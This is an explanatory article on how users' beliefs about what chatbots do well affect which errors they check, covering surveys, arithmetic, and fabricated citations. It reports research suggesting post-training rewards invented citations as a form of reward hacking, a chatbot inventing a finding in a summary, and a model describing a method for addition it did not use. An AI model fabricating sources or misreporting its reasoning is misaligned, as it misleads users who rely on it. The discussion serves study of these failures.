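# How people's beliefs about what AI does well affect which AI errors they catch

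## How checking works and how errors escape it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do sums, find references, summarise documents and give advice, and some of what they write is wrong. Users seldom have time to check every line, so they read some parts of an answer closely and accept the rest with little scrutiny. They choose which parts to check based partly on what they believe AI does well. Research on these choices comes from psychology, human–computer interaction and older work on autopilots and industrial control. Researchers study how closely people's beliefs match the measured performance of AI systems, and whether the gaps explain the errors people miss.

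In a typical case, an office worker asks a chatbot to draft a one-page memo proposing that the team change supplier. The draft contains totals for last year's spending, references to published reports, a summary of the current contract, and a paragraph of advice on how a sceptical colleague will react. It all arrives within seconds, in the same even prose. The worker has ten minutes before the meeting, which is enough time to check only some of the page.

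The worker chooses using a mental model, a working idea of how a system behaves that lets a person predict where it will succeed or fail. A mental model doesn't have to describe the system's inner workings. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, which people can operate without understanding the thermodynamics of cooling. But the model must let people answer what-if questions, such as whether a reference on an obscure point is likely to be real. People who cannot build such a model often fall back on a folk theory, an informal and widely shared belief like "computers are good with numbers".

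People can form a good mental model of a complex algorithm. Popowski and colleagues had 1,250 people predict how 25 different algorithms would rank social media posts. Participants did well even with algorithms built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) if the underlying concept was familiar and coherent, and the algorithm applied it as they would have. When any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to guessing. A chatbot's errors in sums, references and advice probably do not fit a single coherent concept, which makes them harder to predict than a ranking rule.

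An accurate mental model of a chatbot would match its capability profile, which is its measured accuracy on each kind of task. Reliance is acting on an output, and checking is any step a user takes beforehand to find out whether the output is right. A missed error is a wrong output that the user accepts. Overreliance is acting on a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

### Trust in a system and trust in its parts

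The standard vocabulary for the match between people's trust and a system's performance predates chatbots. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They treat trust as an expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust in this sense is an attitude, which they distinguish from the behaviour of relying on the system. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust, which influences whether they rely on it but doesn't settle the matter. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

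People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability. Lee and See describe this match by three properties. Calibration, in their narrower sense, concerns whether the level of trust is above the system's capability (overtrust) or below it (distrust). Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person has poor resolution if they trust two chatbots almost equally when one gets 1 in 100 answers wrong and the other gets 1 in 5 wrong. Specificity is how much trust attaches to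 a particular part or function of a system rather than to the whole system. It also applies to time, since trust can change as performance changes from one moment or situation to the next, or reflect only long-run performance.

Specificity matters most for a general-purpose chatbot because it has many functions with few visible boundaries between them. A satellite navigation unit does one job, so a driver needs little more than an overall impression of its reliability. A chatbot adds up a column of numbers and predicts a colleague's mood in the same window, with no change of mode to prompt the user to adjust their trust. A user could be right about how often the chatbot errs on average and still not know which paragraph to check.

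Some trust carries over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant whose accuracy was set at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Participants who finished one task believing the assistant was ten points more accurate started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. The researchers treat carrying nothing over as the rational benchmark. That is perhaps too strict, because when a user knows nothing else, a system's record on one task is some evidence about its quality on another. In this experiment, though, the assistant's low accuracy on grammar was misleading evidence for anyone who went on to the questions about pictures.

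Users' trust in a chatbot also varies by task. University students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) trusted it more for coding and summarising than for finding references. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 people using a general-purpose AI agent, average trust fell from about 3.9 on advisory and low-stakes tasks to 3.1 when the agent drafted an email. Yet the participants' stated need for verification did not differ significantly between tasks. That could be due to chance in such a small sample, but it is a reason not to infer how much people check from how much they trust.

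### When a check is worth making

A check costs time, and it pays only if the expected benefit is larger:

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss if missed) > cost of checking

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formally models a worker who hands a task to an AI system, including what happens after the worker finds an error. The worker then has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail, so looking for an error is less worthwhile when the worker is unlikely to be able to fix it.

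The longer a user looks for an error, the more likely they are to find it, but each extra minute adds less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a worked example in which finding an error that is present takes five minutes on average. Five minutes of looking then has about a 63% chance of finding the error, and another five raises that to 86%. If a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix later and a caught one takes ten, checking is worth the time once the draft has more than about a 0.85% chance of being wrong.

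Users do not know the true chance of error, so they can apply the rule only with the chance they believe in. In Lijo's model, a lower believed chance never leads to more checking, whatever the relation between effort and detection. With the five-minute search, underestimating the chance of error wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per task once the consequences of the extra missed errors are counted, as long as the true rate is high enough for that worker still to check a little. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about seven minutes to needless checking. Huang and colleagues find a similar asymmetry when their simulated worker believes an AI system is 70% accurate and the real figure is 65%. More workers then hand over tasks in circumstances where doing so lowers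 the quality of the work. Both results come from mathematical models of an idealised worker, not from observations of people.

The memo shows what happens when the worker's beliefs about its parts are wrong. The figures are invented. Suppose a missed error does equal damage in any part, the worker has time for two checks that take equally long, and each check always finds an error if there is one.

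| Part of the memo | Error rate the worker believes | True error rate | Worker's choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 10% | 1% | check | skip |
| References | 2% | 15% | skip | check |
| Summary | 3% | 10% | skip | check |
| Advice | 20% | 5% | check | skip |

The worker applies the rule correctly to the believed rates and checks the advice and the totals. The references and the summary go unchecked, which leaves 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 expected errors per memo, or one error in every four memos on average. Checking the references and the summary instead would have left 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, and even choosing two parts at random would have left only 0.155 on average. The worker expects to have left only 0.05 and so has no reason to feel careless.

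The worker's believed error rates average 8.75% and the true ones 7.75%, so the worker is slightly too suspicious of AI overall. But the worker places more trust in the parts that have more errors, and a warning that "AI makes mistakes" would not change the order in which the worker checks them. Whether real users resemble this worker depends on their beliefs and on measured error rates for each kind of task.

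The simplifying assumptions matter too. Suppose a quick look at the contract catches a bad summary only 30% of the time, while asking someone who knows the colleague catches bad advice 80% of the time. The advice then becomes a better second check than the summary (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 against 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03), even though it is wrong half as often. If a wrong total would do twenty times the damage of a wrong reference, the totals should be checked first at an error rate of 1%. Seeing someone recalculate totals therefore doesn't show that they think AI is bad at arithmetic. The email task in *Assistant or Actor?* has the same ambiguity. Participants strongly wanted to approve the agent's emails before they went out, probably because a sent email can't be taken back.

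The effort of checking also differs between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking takes far less effort than doing the work, with judgement-heavy work, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. For extraction, a tool saves effort even if someone reviews every output. Several users in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) verified answers elsewhere or compared chatbots side by side, and some stopped using AI for tasks it could in principle do because checking took up the time saved.

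When an answer carries no sign of how uncertain it is, people seem to get little help from it in deciding whether to check, and have to rely mostly on their prior beliefs. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw plain answers from a language model showed no significant difference in checking between right and wrong ones. When the interface displayed how uncertain the output was as a whole, they reported an internet search for about 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

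### Three ways an error escapes

Users who check the right part of an AI's answer can still miss an error. Errors escape in three ways. The user may never examine the error, as when the worker skips the references and accepts an invented report. The user may examine it but not recognise it, as when the worker reads the contract's clause on notice periods and fails to see that the summary has changed ninety days to thirty. Or the user may notice that something is off but defer to the AI, as when the worker remembers ninety days, sees thirty, and supposes that the chatbot read the contract more carefully.

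An error escapes if any one of these stages fails. If the worker has a four in five chance at each stage of examining the faulty part, recognising the fault and overruling the AI, the chance of catching the error is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half. The "chance the check finds it" in the rule covers both recognising the error and acting on it. More accurate beliefs about where AI errs help mainly at the first stage, by directing the worker's attention to the parts most likely to be wrong. They may also help at the later stages, since a reader who expects a summary to be sound probably reads it less closely and defers to the AI more easily.

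Radiology has a close precedent. In early experiments described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists looking for small nodules in chest X-rays. About 30% of the errors were failures of search, in which the eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, the eyes rested on it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure of recognition. In the remaining 45%, the radiologists looked longer but still made the wrong decision. The proportions vary, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the traditional view as a roughly equal split among the three. On either count, the experts had looked at most of the findings they missed. The parallel with AI stops at the decision stage, because these radiologists had no machine's answer to defer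 to. Such deference is one component of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence.

To tell the routes apart, a researcher has to record both what the checker looked at and what it accepted. Lijo gave an AI reviewer briefs of nine financial figures and logged each figure it looked up. An error appeared in 30% of the drafts. When told this rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. In all 16 cases where an error escaped, the reviewer had not looked at any line that exposed it, and whenever it did look at such a line, it corrected the error. The false rate therefore let errors through only by reducing what the reviewer looked at. But the reviewer was a single AI model with the costs of checking written into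 its instructions, so the result is not direct evidence about people.

People also seem to miss errors at the later stages. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent on programming tasks while researchers recorded their actions and gaze. Some of the agent's programs had silent defects, which are faults that produce no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some had that evidence in front of them but misread it.

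## What people think AI is good and bad at

The office worker chose what to check based on the error rate they expected in each part of the memo. Pollsters rarely ask for such exact estimates. They ask whether AI is better than people at a task, whether it is good at the task, or whether respondents trust its output, and the answers vary a good deal with the wording.

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel to compare AI with humans at answering three kinds of question. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better and 18% said it is worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, but the poll's margin of error of about four points makes that difference inconclusive. For creativity, 25% said AI is better and 37% said it is worse.

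For all three kinds of question, respondents who said they use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate AI above humans. Using AI may raise people's opinion of it, or people who already think well of it may use it more. Either way, higher ratings on all three look more like greater trust in AI overall than a better sense of where it fails.

Answers to such questions also depend on which people respondents have in mind and what they think of those people. In the same poll, Americans rated AI's thinking above the average high school student's by a net 27 points, but above the average college professor's by only one. Some 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 19% said worse, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to favour AI. When respondents compared AI with themselves, more said it thinks better than said it thinks worse. People who believe AI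 thinks better than they do have some reason to defer to a chatbot when they disagree with it.

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, respondents judged AI against a harder standard, rating how capable it is now at ten tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally". The table combines "much" and "somewhat" better or worse, and leaves out those who answered "about equal" or "not sure".

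| Task | AI better | AI worse |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 22% |
| Creating software | 29% | 27% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 39% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 42% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 43% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 46% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 48% |
| Providing customer service | 15% | 50% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 54% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 58% |

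Between 12% and 20% of respondents were unsure about each task. Many people seem to have no settled belief about how well AI does some tasks, and must make one up on the spot when they get an answer.

### Sums, references and feelings

Most people expect AI to be good at arithmetic. In YouGov's *What do Britons think AI chatbots are good at?*, 66% of Britons thought chatbots would be good at "doing simple sums", the highest figure for any task. General knowledge came next at 65%, followed by checking spelling, grammar and style at 63%. The figure was 55% for complicated mathematics. This drop is consistent with human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI, but people could reasonably have doubts about harder problems without assuming this.

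Omni Calculator's *1 in 3 Americans Received Wrong Calculation Results Using AI* (2026), a survey of 1,014 US adults, found less confidence in AI. The company makes online calculators, so it has an interest in the result. Asked "How much do you trust AI with calculations?", 21% of respondents chose "completely", which the answer options defined as 90–100%, and 46% chose "mostly", defined as 60–90%. Taken literally, people who chose "mostly" expect AI to get between one and four calculations in ten wrong. Yet 38% of respondents said AI was the tool they used most often for calculations, about the same share as chose a traditional calculator.

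Generation Z respondents were more likely than baby boomers to use AI as their main calculating tool (48% against 22%), but less likely to say they trusted it for calculations (20% against 35%). People may accept the risk of a wrong total because AI explains the steps or can make sense of a messy description of a debt.

It is hard to find a survey that asks people how often they think chatbots invent references. The closest is a survey by the chatbot app ChatOn about the faults people have come across, described in BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources*. In it, 19% of respondents said they had come across invented sources or references, compared with 36% for outdated information and 33% for contradictions. These figures count only the faults people noticed. The true order could be different, because readers can sometimes see a contradiction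 in the answer itself but have to search for a reference to discover that it is invented. Some users seem to know about the problem, including the students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, who trusted ChatGPT less with references.

The same difficulty affects questions about factual errors in general. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that 23% of Britons who use AI to find facts said they encountered "hallucinations" (false or made-up statements by AI) very or fairly often, while 17% said they had never noticed one. Among daily users, the figures were 33% and 11%. A daily user who has never noticed a hallucination may not have encountered any, or may have believed some.

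In that survey, 65% of Britons thought chatbots would be good at general knowledge, but only 14% gave them six or more out of ten for trust as a source of factual information, about the same as tabloid newspapers. American polls show a similar gap. 44% of YouGov's respondents rated AI above humans on facts, but when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how much of the time people can trust information from AI, 21% said most or almost all of the time. The polls had different samples, but a person can think AI knows more facts than most people and still think it gets too many wrong to rely on. The second belief matters more for deciding what to check, because an AI that recalls facts better than the average person can still cite a reference that doesn't exist.

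People's trust in chatbots for factual information also varies by subject. In KFF's *Health Misinformation Tracking Poll*, about half of the US public trusted chatbots for reliable information on practical tasks such as cooking, but most adults were not confident that chatbots' health information was accurate. Respondents may think chatbots are less reliable on health, or they may want more certainty when a mistake could hurt them.

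Surveys seldom ask whether AI understands feelings. Therapy, at the bottom of the table above, is the closest task in YouGov's list, and only 5% of Britons thought a chatbot would make a good romantic partner. Other surveys ask how chatbots affect users. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. People who use AI for company view it more favorably. Many of the users surveyed in May 2026 for Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reported comfort and good advice, though more than a third said their bot agreed with them too much. A user would need to know about this fault to discount the chatbot's praise.

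In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to rate, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as "doing computations" and "understanding how others are feeling". The researchers grouped the capacities statistically, and the average rating was 4.60 for the cognitive group and 1.75 for the emotional group. Participants who had first watched a video of under five minutes presenting language models as companions gave higher ratings than the others for both kinds of capacity, but their average for the emotional group was still only 2.15.

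### Accepting a use is not rating an ability

Pew's own surveys have larger samples, recruited by random selection from home addresses, but most of their questions are not about AI's competence. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in each of ten areas. Majorities accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%) and developing new medicines (66%). Most people wanted AI kept out of personal matters. Two-thirds said it should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% said the same about advising people on their faith in God.

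Accepting AI in a role is different from thinking it would do the job well, so these answers don't necessarily show that people believe AI is good at data analysis and bad at relationships. Someone can think AI knows scripture very well and still refuse it a role in religious guidance, because they believe such advice ought to come from a person. The opposite happens with mental health. In Pew's survey, 46% accepted at least a small role for AI in providing support, but only 11% in YouGov's thought it was better than professionals at therapy. People may accept a mediocre helper when the alternative is no help.

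"AI" also means different things to different respondents. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% named chatbots while 8% named robots or science fiction (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Respondents who approve of AI in weather forecasting may be thinking of specialised software, whose performance has little to do with how well a chatbot summarises a contract.

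The 2026 survey also asked the 49% of adults who use chatbots what they use them for. Of these users, 86% search for information, 42% get medical advice, 20% seek emotional support and 8% seek companionship. Most thought chatbots made them more productive (61%) and better informed (58%), while nearly three-quarters saw no effect on their relationships. Like acceptance, use is a poor guide to how competent people think AI is. In KFF's poll, 56% of the people who use or interact with AI were not confident in chatbots' health information, yet many people evidently ask for it.

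### The machine heuristic

Many of these answers fit the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that communication researchers described before chatbots became popular. People use it when they know a machine produced something. They assume that the machine is accurate and objective because it is a machine (the positive form), or that it lacks intuition and feeling and so can't judge anything that requires them (the negative form). The same person can hold both assumptions, and the task determines which one comes to mind. The two forms together would predict the gap Chen and colleagues found between cognitive and emotional capacities.

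S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the effect of positive beliefs about machines in a 2019 experiment with 160 people who made airline reservations through an online agent. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human. Those who already believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than those who didn't, but the two groups treated the human agent alike.

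In the same year, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann published *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, which reported experiments in which consumers trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. When the researchers described a task in a way that made it seem more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it. Making algorithms seem more humanlike in how they understood emotion also increased their use for subjective tasks.

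Those experiments predate ChatGPT, but the recent polls fit them at the extremes, with people rating AI well on factual questions and translation and badly on therapy. The pattern is less clear in the middle of the list. Driving has a fairly objective standard of success, yet 54% of YouGov's respondents rated AI worse than professional drivers, a larger share than rated it worse than TV scriptwriters. The danger of a crash probably contributes to this, and news coverage of accidents may too. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore also found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person even when forecasting romantic attraction, perhaps because a numerical forecast seems objective whatever it is about.

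Some heavy users of chatbots see them as rational and objective even on personal matters. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, interviewed seven people in South Korea who used language models for many everyday decisions. Five sought help with conflicts or relationships. One valued ChatGPT's rationality and thought human advice was less consistent because it could vary with the moment or with earlier conversations. Another confided in it about her boyfriend and praised it for being both objective and sympathetic. The interviews show that some users think a neutral machine is suited to a task most people call subjective, but with only seven participants, all chosen for how much they used AI, they can't establish how common this view is.

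The heuristic is a coarse guide to checking. A worker who applied it to the memo would examine the advice about the sceptical colleague and check everything else less carefully, because totals, references and a contract summary all look like objective work. The heuristic gives no reason to trust the totals more than the references, even though the references were wrong fifteen times as often in the invented example.

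### Folk theories of chatbots

People's own descriptions of AI imply more specific expectations. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,790 usable metaphors from US adults between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants were asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and answered by completing the phrase "AI is like" and giving a reason. The most common groups compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Others included an assistant (8%), a library (5%) and a teacher (3%).

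People may look for errors in different places depending on what they compare AI to. One participant compared it to a smart scientific calculator with internet access that still needs the right input to give an accurate output. Someone with this view who gets an odd result will probably recheck their question before they suspect the answer. A person who pictures a search engine will expect a reference to exist, since a search engine can return a poor source but doesn't usually make one up. The participant who wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer" has little reason to look for errors. People who compared AI to an assistant were often more guarded, and one mentioned that it can be prone to mistakes. These inferences about checking are plausible, but Cheng and colleagues did not observe anyone checking an answer.

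Age, gender, ethnicity and amount of AI use explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI. Adding the metaphors they used for AI, and the impressions those metaphors conveyed, raised this to 21%. Over the study period, comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. The metaphors came to convey more warmth but slightly less competence, so people who came to see AI as more humanlike did not necessarily come to think it more capable. The data end in August 2024, and both chatbots and the public's experience of them have changed since.

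*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) interviewed users about how ChatGPT produces a response and found three mental models. Some users had barely thought about it, and one spoke of "some kinds of magic I don't know". Others pictured a "super searcher" with separate parts for understanding the query, gathering the information and writing the reply. The rest, all of whom had technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that predicts its output, which the researchers labelled a "stochastic parrot". The super-searcher model matters most for references, because people who hold it believe the system looks something up, whether or not it actually does.

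In *Into the black box*, a focus-group study, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that users built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used the chatbots. For example, two of Kim and colleagues' heavy users thought of a language model as an average decision-maker, whose training on vast amounts of data guaranteed at least ordinary competence. One of them considered his own social understanding below average, so he relied on the model for social decisions. He turned to colleagues for research ideas, where average was not good enough.

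A folk theory also affects how people interpret an error they notice. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Amon Rapp and colleagues of reactions to nonsensical answers. Users with a computer science background or long experience of language models saw such an answer as a malfunction and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. Both groups noticed the problem, but only the first had a theory that explained it as an ordinary error, which they might look for next time.

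### From folk theories to mistakes

Folk theories of AI are usually partly true, which helps explain why they last. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes what is right in each of six common ideas and the mistake people make when they treat that part as the whole story.

| Idea | What is true in it | Mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI is just autocomplete | Its basic training is to predict the next word or part of a word | Dismissing what the full product can do, especially with tools |
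| AI gives the average of the internet | It learns patterns from a huge body of text | Assuming that bland answers are inevitable |
| AI just memorises its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Treating every output as copied text |
| AI remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself is fixed during use, but products may store information separately | Trusting it to have learned from past chats, or assuming that it keeps nothing |
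| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | Overlooking how that training changes the model's knowledge and skills |
| AI thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It performs many tasks well without a humanlike mind | Crediting it with beliefs and intentions, or dismissing its abilities |

Several of these beliefs could misdirect a person's checking. Someone who believes that AI is just autocomplete will expect the same errors from a bare language model as from one that can consult a database. Lin cites a system that let a language model query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A user who expects the same errors from both would waste time checking answers that came from a reliable tool. Someone who believes that AI only reproduces memorised text could check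 too little, because they will assume that every reference was copied from somewhere. And a user who corrected a chatbot's mistake last week may stop looking for it, believing that the chatbot has learned from the correction. Whether the correction carries over depends on what the product stores and feeds back into later conversations.

Lin argues for these links by analyzing how the systems work and citing published examples, but does not establish how many users hold each idea or whether those users miss more errors.

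Technically trained people can hold folk theories too. Lin uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, not the person who gives it, so a researcher can hold an informal theory alongside a technical one. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broader academic critique of large language models, which included the sources of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory when people reused one part of that critique as a complete account of what AI is. The view that only technically trained users held in the 2023 interviews can therefore mislead too.

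Lin finds the same habit in the rules that scientific publishers set for authors. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", and that some have no information published after a certain date. Lin objects that in both warnings the Association treats the model as if it worked alone, although many products now search for current sources and a passage's reliability depends on how someone checked it. The Association and the publisher SAGE also state in their policies that AI cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. That statement gives editors no information about which parts of an AI-assisted manuscript are likely to be wrong.

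## What AI does well and badly on arithmetic, citations and social reasoning

An editor deciding which parts of a manuscript to check needs to know how often AI gets each kind of task wrong. Researchers have measured error rates for arithmetic, citations and advice about people. The results depend heavily on the product, because a chatbot that can search the web or run code makes different errors from the same model without those tools. Models also change every few months, so an error rate describes only the models tested, as they were at the time.

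### Arithmetic

Unlike a calculator, which follows a rule for adding digits, a language model produces the digits of an answer as it produces words, by predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. This works well for 7 + 5, because the sum and its answer appear together in countless documents. Hardly any document contains 45,617 + 54,382, so the model can't rely on having seen the answer. It also writes the answer from left to right, whereas people add from right to left and carry as they go. The answer to that sum is 99,999, but if the second number were one larger, a carry starting at the last digit would change the first and make the answer 100,000.

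Models learn something like a method for addition. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) traced additions through a model and found that it first approximates the total, then refines it using the remainders from dividing by 2, 5 and 10. The two steps happen mostly in different parts of the network. If the approximation puts a total between 104 and 112, and the remainder from dividing by 10 is 8, the total must be 108. If the approximation is off by ten, the result is 98 or 118, which has the right last digit and looks plausible.

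*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach, but this was not the method it had used. The working a chatbot gives after a sum may therefore differ from the process that produced the answer, although a reader can still use it to redo the sum.

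"AI is bad at arithmetic" was a fair description of early models, which could manage only short sums. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues reported that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, added two-digit numbers without error but got about 80% of three-digit additions and only about 10% of five-digit ones right. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

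Language models did much better at arithmetic when they wrote out the steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples that spelled out each step, and its score on school word problems rose from 18% to 57%. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text the model works from, so it doesn't have to produce the final answer in one go. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to write long workings like these before they answer.

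The other improvement was to hand the calculation to a computer program. In *PAL* (2022), Luyu Gao, Aman Madaan and colleagues had a model write a short program for each word problem and then ran the program. When they replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell from about 66% to 23% with written steps, but only from 72% to about 61% with programs. Running code prevents calculation errors, but the total will still be wrong if the program adds up the wrong rows.

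AI's best mathematical results now go far beyond school problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026, AI systems proved results that research mathematicians had sought for decades.

Chatbots did much worse on everyday calculation in a test published in late 2025 by Omni Calculator, an online calculator company. For its ORCA benchmark, the company gave ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 500 practical problems in finance, health, physics and other fields. They got between 45% and 63% right. Rounding errors made up about 35% of the mistakes, and calculation errors another 33%. The grading was strict, and an answer counted as wrong if the chatbot rounded too early. That kind of error might not matter to someone estimating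 a restaurant bill, but it could matter to someone comparing mortgages.

The research results and the ORCA results come from different ways of using AI. A research system can work for hours, make many attempts and discard those that fail a check, whereas ORCA graded single replies to ordinary questions. A person who can prove a new theorem can nearly always work out a loan payment, but it is less safe to assume the same of AI. Lexin Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that AI can fail on easy problems while solving hard ones.

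Whether AI is still bad at arithmetic therefore depends on the product and how it answers. A chatbot that runs code should add a column of figures about as reliably as a spreadsheet. A quick reply without code can still contain slips, especially with long numbers or several steps, and users of free or fast versions may get such replies by default. ORCA's error rates probably overstate those of today's chatbots, since newer models have replaced the ones it tested. For the totals in the memo, the worker should look for a sign that the chatbot ran code, then check that it included the right invoices.

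### Why invented references look right

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise one of his own studies. According to the summary, the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analysed poems that members of two community groups had written about environmental change. It did not examine memory and contained no figure of 27%. The summary also dated the study to 2019 instead of 2018.

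Citations go wrong in three main ways: the source may not exist, its details may be wrong, or it may not support the claim. Claude's summary had a wrong date and an unsupported claim. Anyone who looked up Illingworth's paper would have found it, but they would have had to read it to discover that it doesn't contain the cited finding.

Fabricated references can be convincing because real references follow strict patterns. A model trained on a vast number of reference lists learns which surnames, journals and title words tend to appear together on a subject. When it can't recall a suitable paper, it can still complete the pattern, and the result has the features readers use to recognise a reference. Some of the parts may be real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes references that attach real authors to titles nobody has published.

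Invented references differ slightly from real ones. Naser trained a simple program to tell them apart from their text alone. Given one of each, it rated the invented reference as more suspicious about 88% of the time. Readers probably can't tell them apart by eye. Different models also tend to invent different references. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time.

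Training may also encourage fabrication. Developers start with a base model, which only continues text, and turn it into a chatbot through post-training. This stage teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare open models before and after post-training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking the post-trained models for citations raised the rate sharply, and by 13 to 28 percentage points more than asking for a longer answer did, depending on the version of the analysis.

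One explanation for invented citations is that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, because the people or programs rating them seldom check the sources. To test whether such a rater would favour invention, Naboulsi built a program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But a model that has learned to follow instructions might also produce references because the user asked for them. Naboulsi considers the reward explanation possible but unproven, because a proper test would require changing the reward during training.

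Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that didn't request any. Users often ask for sources because they want an answer they can trust, but if the chatbot can't look anything up, that request may cause it to invent a reference.

### Citation errors with and without web search

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 supplied for short literature reviews were invented, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Later models tested without web search have continued to invent references.

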